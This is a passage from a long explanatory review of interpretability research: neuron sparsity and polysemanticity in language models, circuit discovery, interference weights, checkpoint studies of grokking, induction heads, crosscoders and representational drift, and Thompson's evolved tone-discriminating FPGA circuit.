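A month after the essay, Cammarata and his colleagues published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which examined another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The layers of this mixture-of-experts model contain many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token, or piece of text.

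The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them. For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated neurons (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Early research on language models found that ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about a tenth. By that rule, a rise of 2.9% is like training the model with a little over half the computing power. This is a real drop in performance, but much smaller than the one Bushnaq estimated for a single autoencoder.

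The researchers also sorted the times each neuron mattered into "modes", based on which other neurons activated it and which used its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one far more important than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second AI could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A vague description could do well on this test, because "American states" separates passages about Colorado from random text almost as well as "Colorado" does. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones the AI guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations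 could repair. The agents could also write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The names did well in these tests, but the results depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recommends tests on gibberish, on strange tokens that make models misbehave, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These are more like the situations that worry people about AI. The post also proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

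The sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep to hold the rise in loss at 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which don't use experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many.

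| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 7.8% figure excludes the neurons in the shared expert, a part of Goodfire's model that is always on and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. The study also reports figures that include those neurons. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or needs 12% to stay within the same loss if all the neurons are ranked together.

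Neurons in experts look unusually selective partly because the router has already sorted the text they receive. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method grouped the same tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

These results don't refute the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, because each neuron could have a clear meaning even if a model uses 286,000 of them at once. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test that claim. The results so far mainly weaken the hope that readable neurons will make large models quick to explain.

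### From neurons to circuits

A complete explanation of a token may be out of reach, but researchers can try to explain one aspect of it. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, so that the model continues "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". To find them, they compared pairs of sentences and gave each neuron a score:

score = (change in the neuron's activation) × (slope of the output with respect to that activation)

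In the "exclusive or" network, changing the inputs from 1 and 0 to 1 and 1 raises both hidden activations by 1. The slopes are the weights into the output neuron, 1 and −2, so the scores are also 1 and −2. They add up to −1, the change in the output. In a language model the slopes vary, so Arora and colleagues used simplified slopes to choose the neurons and then checked the choice on the original model.

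A good circuit should pass two tests. The model should keep the behaviour when researchers replace every other neuron's activation with its average, and lose it when they replace the circuit's activations instead. About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, which is close to the number of autoencoder features needed. Neurons looked worse in earlier studies partly because researchers measured the combined output of a whole block of neurons. Measuring each neuron's own activation made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

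Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that linked the city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations. This identifies a step in the model's reasoning and shows that the answer depends on it, which labeling neurons alone would not do.

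Researchers had chosen these tasks in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead used the model's own activity to find what to study. They scored the neurons of the same Llama model on ten million prompts, linked neurons that were important together unusually often, and used an algorithm to sort these into groups they call communities.

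One community of six neurons, in six different layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential". With the six neurons switched off, it predicts "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an". Shilov and colleagues also switched off almost all of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, keeping only these six and four others that are important for nearly everything. On most prompts that ended in "an", the prediction hardly changed. Removing just one of the six has almost no effect, because the others compensate.

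This clearly explains one small rule, but it doesn't explain why the model chose "essential" rather than "important", which also begins with a vowel. The other layers were still working normally during the experiment, and most of that choice may happen in them.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities, including ones that close brackets, copy a name from earlier in the text and add numbers. On 10.3% of new prompts, a community accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. On 3.3%, it accounted for at least twelve of the model's 32 layers. Their method may have missed some communities, and they think some computations may not be confined to a small number of neurons.

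A circuit found for one example may also be of little use for understanding the next. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five models with six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest scores. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical selection were also selected in at least half of the examples of the same task. Switching off these common neurons harmed performance on their own task far more than on other tasks. But of all the neurons that either of two standard scoring methods identified as common to a task, only 16% were identified by both.

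Li and Subramani got the opposite result with larger parts, such as whole blocks of neurons. The same blocks appeared in most examples of a task, but switching them off damaged unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself. Arora and colleagues' result probably differs partly because their sentences followed four fixed templates, which makes the model more likely to treat them all the same way. Li and Subramani also selected many more neurons, over 20,000 each time, though they found little overlap at other sizes too.

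### When the parts are clear but the wiring is not

Even if neurons have clear meanings, superposition may still occur in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks this is usual in language models that use most of their capacity. She argues that superposition in the neurons too would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also thinks compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons even though superposition is common elsewhere in the same model.

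This would make circuits harder to read from the weights. Suppose one neuron writes to the stream along the direction for A in the pentagon, and a later neuron reads along the direction for B. The two directions overlap by 0.31, so the weights seem to show a connection between the neurons. If A and B are unrelated, that connection is only a side effect of storing five features in two dimensions.

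Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A large interference weight can join two parts of the model that are never active at the same time, and someone reading the weights could easily mistake it for part of a mechanism. Anthropic had earlier found many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens, and suspected that they were interference.

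Turner and colleagues trained a single-layer language model so they could study the problem in full. They scored each connection by how much it affected the model's output and whether the effect was helpful. If researchers could reliably identify interference weights this way, they might remove them and be left with a smaller set of connections that matter. They would need to do this even with a perfect list of features, because knowing what the features mean doesn't show which connections between them matter.

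### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Several well-known researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* gives their responses from MIT Technology Review. Potts considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, objected that it gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. He estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

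Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles that have a recognisable job, while Hilton is estimating how much of a model's workings people can explain, so the two figures need not conflict. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and leading models have far more. An explanation would have to cover which of those pairs interact, when, and to what effect. The gap between recognising neurons' jobs and explaining a model shows in the communities that Shilov and colleagues found, where even a partial explanation was available for only about a tenth of the prompts.

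Potts's objection has weakened since the essay appeared. Tigges and colleagues have published a detailed study of one model, and Shone and Dunlap, working independently of Goodfire, also found that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. They report that steering a model with individual neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods. These results make it hard to dismiss the claim about names as a hunch. Nanda's view is still reasonable, though, because most of what his team found difficult comes after the naming.

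Cammarata accepts part of the criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, he acknowledges that some readers took his claims too far and says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a lot, a researcher could name every neuron correctly and still miss much of what the network represents, just as someone can know the sound of every letter without knowing what the words mean.

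### Networks trained to be easier to read

Researchers can also try to keep neurons from mixing several meanings by training a network so that few neurons are active or few connections exist. Each computation then has fewer parts, and interference between them is less of a problem.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model of this kind as a testbed for interpretability methods. In one example, the model is given a story about a hungry character who goes looking for something to do, and it predicts the word "eat". The circuit behind this prediction has three groups of neurons. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others represent the character and the hunger, and neurons in later layers promote "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and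 "wonder" became more likely.

This is an explanation as well as a set of names, because it describes how the parts combine and predicts what happens when one changes. But it is only one example, of a kind most readers could have guessed from the sentence.

The main drawback of such networks is how much computing power they need. Superposition lets a network store five features in two neurons, so a network that cannot use it needs five. Setting most weights to zero doesn't save much computation either, because the chips that run neural networks are designed to multiply full tables of numbers. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained language models with very few nonzero weights in 2025, estimated that these needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, which is too much for any company to train a leading model this way.

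Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became readable without getting any larger, so readable neurons may not require a larger model. But sparse training also reduces the number of connections, a benefit that ordinary training doesn't provide. Researchers could use small sparse models to learn what a mechanism looks like and then search for it in a large ordinary model. They would have to confirm by ablation or patching that the large model uses the same mechanism.

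## What checkpoints show about how abilities form

Researchers who label neurons or trace circuits usually study the finished network. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks this often misleads them. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she adapts a well-known remark about biology and evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". Stochastic gradient descent is gradient descent on small batches of examples. On this view, researchers should study checkpoints as well as the final model.

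### Leftovers from training

Saphra made the argument at length in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She writes that Europeans believed for centuries that nesting birds were honoured to find a cuckoo's egg, because the birds fed the cuckoo chick more eagerly than their own. People saw that the cuckoo was exploiting these birds only when they considered how it evolved. Part of a neural network can also seem to have a purpose it doesn't have. It may have lost an earlier function, as the human tailbone did, or it may be a side effect of training that never had one.

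Some image classifiers develop neurons that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from developing, the networks performed better, which suggests that these neurons are not necessary for recognising cats.

Ablating a neuron at the end of training doesn't always show what the neuron does, because it may interact so strongly with the rest of the model that switching it off does general damage. Saphra suggests looking at the timing, since a structure and the ability it produces should arise together. She and her colleagues saw this in a masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words. One type of internal structure developed, and immediately afterwards the model improved rapidly at some difficult points of grammar.

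Timing alone is not strong evidence, because many things change at once early in training. Saphra accepts that causal claims require experiments, and that researchers can often see what a part of a model does without knowing its history. The result about cat neurons came from an experiment on training, and nobody could have found it just by looking through old checkpoints.

Checkpoints are more useful for ruling out alternative explanations. Saphra's co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The classifiers fell into clusters that handled new data differently. The checkpoints showed that the worse cluster was not just a group of slower runs that would eventually join the better one. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others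 did move to the better cluster.

### A network that adds on a dial

The most complete account of an ability forming comes from a study of a small network that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add modulo 113, which means that counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. It was a transformer, like today's language models, but had only one layer, 512 neurons and fewer than 250,000 parameters.

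There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

The network soon got every training question right, but its accuracy on questions it hadn't trained on stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those questions climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

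Nanda worked out from the finished weights how the network adds. It places each number a on a circle, at k × a/113 of a full turn, where k is a frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point on the circle, just as counting past 112 leads back to 0.

With a frequency of 14, 100 is at 1,400/113 turns, which is twelve whole turns plus 44/113 of a turn (about 140 degrees). 20 is at 54/113 of a turn (about 172 degrees). Adding the two gives 98/113 of a turn, which is the position of 7.

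The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using identities from school trigonometry. If w is 2πk/113, these are:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for any other. But one frequency does not separate the answers clearly. At a frequency of 14, an answer wrong by 8 is 112/113 of a turn away, almost a full circle, so it scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five have equal weight, the right answer gets 5, an answer wrong by 8 gets 1.4, and an answer wrong by 1 gets about −2.

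Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. The explanation therefore covers nearly everything the network needs for this task. Nobody can yet explain a large language model this completely.

The network may also contain the kind of leftover Saphra describes. Its table for converting numbers into sines and cosines has a sixth strong frequency, which later parts of the network hardly use. Anyone who read only that table would probably conclude that the algorithm uses the sixth frequency. Checkpoints could show whether the network once relied on it.

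### What happened before the jump

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they looked for it at earlier points in training, using two measures. To calculate the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's outputs and measured how wrong the answers were. To calculate the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training questions, which shows how well the network could do from memory.

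| Passes through the data | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first period, the network memorized the training questions. In the second, it gradually built the algorithm and relied less on memory, although neither its training loss nor its test loss changed much. In the third, weight decay removed most of what it had memorized, and the test loss fell, presumably because the leftover memorized answers had been interfering with its answers to new questions.

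The network's accuracy jumped after the algorithm behind it had been forming for about 8,000 passes. Someone who measured only accuracy would have seen a long period with no apparent progress, so this result strongly supports studying checkpoints.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

The two measures depend on knowing the five frequencies, which the researchers got from the finished network. An observer at the 5,000th pass would not have known which frequencies to keep. Frequencies from an earlier run would not have helped either. The researchers trained four more networks from different random seeds, and all of them learned the same algorithm but with different sets of three or four frequencies. They all finished memorizing after about 1,400 passes, but the jump came at a different time in each.

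Two other measures don't require knowing which frequencies the network uses. The total size of the weights fell steadily during the long plateau, but an observer could not have inferred from this what the network was learning. The concentration of the weights in a few frequencies rose slowly at first and sharply only during the third period, when the test loss was already dropping.

An observer who had studied one such network could at least look for sines and cosines in the next. Nanda and colleagues could explain the sudden change after it happened, but they could not predict when it would come, because they knew of no threshold that the measures had to reach.

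These findings also depend on how one trains the network. When it trained on 60% or more of the questions, it learned to answer new ones straight away. Without weight decay or another method that discourages memorizing, the jump never happened. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. The four extra runs therefore show that the result holds across random seeds, but not that every network adds this way.

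A mechanism can also look messier than it is. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use nearly every frequency, so researchers suspected a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they were using the wrong mathematical tool. Writing each number as a power of the same base turns multiplication into addition of the exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5 (2 × 6 is 12, or 5 modulo 7). Analysing the network in terms of these exponents revealed only a few prominent frequencies and clear groups of neurons. Even a complete set of checkpoints would not have revealed the algorithm to someone tracking the wrong frequencies.

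### Induction heads

Language models undergo at least one sudden change of their own, when they form the induction heads that continue a repeated pattern. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a text mentions "Kasparov", which the model reads as "Kas", "par" and "ov", and a later sentence begins with "Kas". Two heads cooperate to continue the name:

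1. A head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, so the first "par" carries the information that it came after "Kas".
2. At the second "Kas", a head in a later layer searches for a token that came after "Kas", finds "par" and makes it a more likely prediction.

The second head needs the output of the first, so an ordinary model with only one layer can't do this. Catherine Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models in 2022. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) recounts that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the induction heads formed.

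Olsson's team measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage, when it has more text to draw on, than tokens near the start. Before the change, the difference in loss was less than 0.15. Afterwards it was about 0.4 in models of all sizes, so the models typically gave late tokens about 1.5 times the probability they gave early ones.

Here the structure and the ability appear together in many models, as Saphra would expect. Olsson's team also altered the models' design so that induction heads could form more easily. The change then came earlier, and it occurred even in models with one layer. Switching heads off gave the team strong causal evidence for small models without ordinary neurons, but their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

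Aoyama (2026) describes it as established that these heads form early, regardless of model size. This is probably the best example of a finding from small models that also applies to larger ones. But copying is a simple task. *Beyond Induction Heads* trained models on a harder one, in which they had to infer from examples what to do. This ability formed in several phases, each with a different circuit. More complicated abilities may therefore rarely form in a single clean transition.

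### Matching features between checkpoints

Much of this research relies on Pythia, a set of language models that EleutherAI released so that others could study training. The models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and the public can download up to 154 checkpoints of each. *Pythia* (2023) explains that every model saw the same data in the same order, and that researchers can look up exactly what a model had seen by any checkpoint. Researchers can therefore rule out data order as the reason when two of the models differ. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) cites the suite's nine further training runs from different random seeds as another advantage.

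Researchers who have the checkpoints still need a way to compare them. They could train a sparse autoencoder on each one, but each autoencoder would produce its own list of features, and the tenth feature in one list would not correspond to the tenth in another. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders, which produce a single list of features for several checkpoints.

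The researchers run the same text through, say, three checkpoints and record the activations, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The crosscoder combines them into one list of features, f, and then rebuilds each set of activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁·x₁ + W₂·x₂ + W₃·x₃ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁·f + c₁

x̂₂ = D₂·f + c₂

x̂₃ = D₃·f + c₃

As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the errors in the rebuilt activations and penalises the use of features. Each feature has a separate arrow in each of D₁, D₂ and D₃. If a feature's arrow has a length of 0.2 at one checkpoint and 1.8 at a later one, the later checkpoint accounts for 1.8/2.0, or 90%, of the total length, so the feature mostly developed after the earlier checkpoint. If the lengths are similar, both checkpoints have the feature.

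The crosscoder matches features across checkpoints by the text that activates them, so a feature's direction can change from one checkpoint to the next. The model may represent the same feature with quite different neurons at each checkpoint.

A long arrow doesn't show that the model uses the feature for a particular task, so Bayazit and colleagues also estimated what would happen without it. Their main task was making a verb agree with its subject. They took the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one and estimated how much this would rise if they removed a feature. They then worked out how a feature's total effect was divided among the checkpoints. These are some of the results for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters:

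| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied largely on particular word pieces. Later it relied more on grammatical categories. Its accuracy on these tests rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and then hardly changed. But its features kept changing, so most of this change would not have shown up in its accuracy.

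The researchers found a similar trend in OLMo-1B, which trained on 3 trillion tokens. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some early features worked in only one language, such as a feature that detected the main verb of an English sentence. Later features worked across several languages. Hindi was a partial exception, since most of the features it shared with other languages detected things like punctuation.

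The trend is more convincing because it appears in three families of models, but the method involves a lot of judgement. The researchers chose their checkpoints after seeing where accuracy and activations had changed, and people named the features by reading the text that activated them. The researchers also estimated each feature's effect from slopes instead of removing the feature, and they studied only the middle layer.

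The crosscoders also lost some information. Using the rebuilt activations usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, but a rise close to 0.2 can be large. If the loss was 2.5, it is an 8% increase. By the rule that ten times the computing power lowers the loss by a tenth, an 8% increase is like training the model with less than a fifth of the computing power. The lost information could include features that behaved differently over time.

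### Parts that change their jobs

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked a model's own components, so they didn't need to train a second network. They asked 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B and the finished model for 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*, and traced each answer back to the attention heads and blocks of neurons that contributed to it.

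At the first checkpoint, 113 of the model's 1,024 heads were active in these answers, and 94 of them contributed to text of all kinds. By the end, 423 were active, including 78 that specialised in one type of question, such as capitals (up from 8), and 99 that contributed only to particular facts (up from 11). The model seems to have started with general-purpose heads and developed specialised ones later.

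The specialised heads were also the least stable. Of all the heads that specialised in particular facts at the last checkpoint, in the finished model, or in both, only a fifth did so in both. The blocks of neurons were more stable, but each contains thousands of neurons, so a block can keep the same role while the neurons that matter inside it change.

According to Cammarata, the neuron that spread from "diy" to "do it yourself" had started with just the letters "iy", which the full phrase doesn't contain. A researcher who saw this neuron only in the finished model might think it had two unrelated meanings. Its history shows how one led to the other, which is the kind of case Saphra has in mind. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret. They too had spread from one thing to something closely related.

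This makes his explanation of mixed neurons more plausible, but a few histories can't show how common the pattern is. It is also easy to find a link between two meanings after seeing both. A stricter test would be to predict from an early checkpoint what else a neuron will come to respond to.

### The same behaviour in different neurons

A neuron's growth is easy to follow if the neuron keeps its role. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) tested whether neurons generally do this in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes computer code. The study covered 169 elements of the programming language Python, such as the "for" that begins a loop.

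In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) generated hundreds of short programs containing each element, and hundreds in which the same word appeared in another role, such as inside a comment. The element's "carriers" were the 7,373 neurons (5%) whose activations differed most between the two groups. When Wilam repeated this with a second set of programs, 84% of the carriers were the same. The 16% difference measures how much the result can vary without any change in the model.

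For 16 of the elements, Python's grammar sometimes determines what comes next. For example, the line "for x in y" must end in a colon. OpenCoder learned these cases within the first 4% of training, and its loss on them was mostly flat after that. But the carriers of all 169 elements were still changing at the last checkpoint, after 2 trillion tokens.

Typically, only 14% of the neurons that carried an element at the 4% mark still did so at the end. Wilam confirmed by ablation that the role had moved. In the finished model, switching off the current carriers raised the loss by 0.40 more than switching off an equally large random set of neurons. Switching off the old carriers raised it by only 0.14 more than a random set did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

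Wilam compares this to "representational drift" in animals, where the neurons involved in a behaviour change over weeks while the behaviour stays the same. The best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job, and training moves the network among them. In a simple version of this, swapping the two hidden neurons of the "exclusive or" network doesn't change its answers. OpenCoder's carriers also tended to come from a lasting pool. Of the neurons that dropped out of an element's set, 57% later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that had not just dropped out.

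Wilam expected the carriers to settle and wrote down nine predictions about when this would happen before looking at the record, which researchers in this area rarely do. No element settled, so most of the predictions could not be checked. To test whether the method could detect settling, Wilam inserted artificial settling points into the data. The method detected over 99% of the abrupt ones, but it could not detect gradual settling that began in the second half of training.

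Wilam also used the data to test Cammarata's idea about growth. If neurons leave an element's set because they are spreading to related things, their response to related elements should rise as they leave. But it rose no more than their response to unrelated elements. This is evidence against growth as the main cause of drift in this model, though individual neurons could still grow as Cammarata describes.

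A model remains readable after drift because it still represents the information clearly, but in different neurons. At each trained checkpoint Wilam tested, a newly trained probe could tell whether a word was in its usual role with a typical accuracy of at least 99.8%. A crosscoder can therefore show that a feature persisted while Wilam's method shows that its neurons changed, and both results can be right. Developers who label neurons or train a probe halfway through training should check the labels or the probe again at the end.

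Smaller sets of neurons may be more stable. Wilam cites a study of the neurons that help Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. The number of these neurons fell from 555 to a few dozen, which then largely persisted, although the attention heads involved kept changing in all ten runs of one model. Another study found that over 80% of the neurons that recur across independently trained copies of GPT-2 Small kept their roles between steps 100,000 and 300,000. But a third study, of facts in OLMo-7B, found that the most important 1% of neurons at one checkpoint overlapped by at most about 10% with the most important 1% at a checkpoint tens of thousands of steps away. Whether a model's neurons seem stable therefore depends on how researchers select them.

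Wilam's result comes from one training run of one model, OpenCoder. The learning rate was also constant, whereas developers usually lower it towards the end of training. When OpenCoder's developers lowered it in a later phase, the carriers of all 169 elements changed more slowly. But they changed the training data at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the slowdown.

### Gaps in the record

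The distance between checkpoints can create false patterns. In Wilam's first analysis, twelve elements seemed to settle near the end of training. But Wilam had compared each checkpoint with a later one, and near the end the later one had to be closer, so the carriers had less time to change. The overlap of one fifth that Hakimi's team found comes from checkpoints that were too far apart to show how the heads changed. Their last checkpoint before the finished model came after 838 billion tokens, and the finished model was trained on about 2.7 trillion. The heads might have changed continually in between or all at once.

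Many checkpoint records also start too late to show what forms early in training. OpenCoder's first public checkpoint comes after 4.2 billion tokens, when the carriers of every element Wilam studied had already formed. The first checkpoint Hakimi's team used comes after 20 billion tokens. Induction heads typically form before either checkpoint. Pythia's checkpoints start much earlier, so Bayazit's team could begin with one at 128 million tokens.

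Kendiukhov compares studying finished models to an autopsy, and hopes that watching training will let developers step in before a dangerous ability has formed. To do this, they would need frequent checkpoints from the right period, which they can arrange, and they would need to recognise the ability before it was complete. Even the people who later explained the addition network perfectly had not known what to look for.

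The models in these studies are small. Wilam's has 1.5 billion parameters, the models studied with crosscoders have about 1 billion, and OLMo-7B has 7 billion. Larger models could be studied too, since *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) mentions public checkpoints for a version of BLOOM with 176 billion parameters. But Bayazit's team expects crosscoders to become difficult to use beyond 7 billion parameters when there are many checkpoints to compare.

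None of these studies examined a leading commercial model. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that give researchers some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints from training, and that researchers even more rarely see more than one run of a large model. She considers repeated runs especially valuable. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across many random seeds, they are probably connected, and researchers can't see that from one model. To find out which parts of a model's development were due to its random seed, a company would have to train the model again, however many checkpoints it had saved from the first run.

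## Whether systems produced by genetic algorithms can be explained afterwards

Saphra borrowed her argument for studying checkpoints from evolutionary biology, and genetic algorithms let researchers try it on populations that actually evolve. Bostrom and Yudkowsky named these algorithms alongside neural networks when they imagined a loan program that nobody could explain. But a genetic algorithm is a search method that can produce a circuit, a neural network or source code, and some of these are much easier to explain than others.

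### A circuit that tells two tones apart

The best-known puzzling design is a circuit that Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex and described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a new list of bits. The experiment used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. A list of 1,800 bits determined what the 100 cells computed and how they connected to their neighbours.

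The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the waves, but this circuit had none. Its cells responded in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, over 200,000 times as long.

The algorithm started with 50 random lists of bits. A computer loaded each list onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the list by the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. It carried the best list over unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering lists from the current 50. Higher-scoring lists were more likely to be parents. The best circuit in the first generation output 5 volts regardless of the tone. By about generation 4,100, the best one made no visible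 errors. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used a form of ablation, fixing the outputs of as many cells as he could at constant values without harming the circuit. This left 32 cells, and some of them had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. One of these cells had an output connected to nothing, though two working connections passed through the cell. Fixing that output still badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected an interaction through the power supply or an electromagnetic effect.

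The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had been exposed to during the run. It made brief errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and it also did worse on a second chip of the same model. The algorithm had tested designs in only one place, so it had not selected for those that would work elsewhere. After 100 more generations in the new position, it found a perfect circuit again. Thompson proposed testing every design on about ten chips at different temperatures.

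### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later tried to find out how the circuit worked. They had the complete design, but it failed when they simulated it or rebuilt it from separate components, so they had to study the chip itself. They measured its power use, routed internal signals to the outside one at a time, and built a small extra circuit to catch pulses too short to observe directly.

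They found that the circuit responds to how long the input stays high in each cycle, which is 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher one. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the circuit settles into a fixed state, and none of their measurements show any further activity until the input drops. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output is correct for the length of time the input was high.

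Thompson and Layzell found a clue in the circuit's ancestors. The first ancestor that distinguished the tones at all had an output that oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its parent had the same logic diagram but always oscillated at the slower rate. They found similar oscillations in one section of the final circuit, and worked out how two other sections turned them into a steady output. They could reproduce this part in simulation. This mechanism also explained the role of the cells that seemed unconnected, which lay on or beside the paths between the sections and affected the timing of the signals.

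The researchers never found out how the length of the pulse affects the oscillations. They ruled out circulating pulses and heating, and guessed that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip. They had therefore explained how the circuit turns a small difference into a clear answer, but not where the difference comes from. They could still conclude that the circuit is very unlikely to work for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, because it returns to the same logical state in every cycle.

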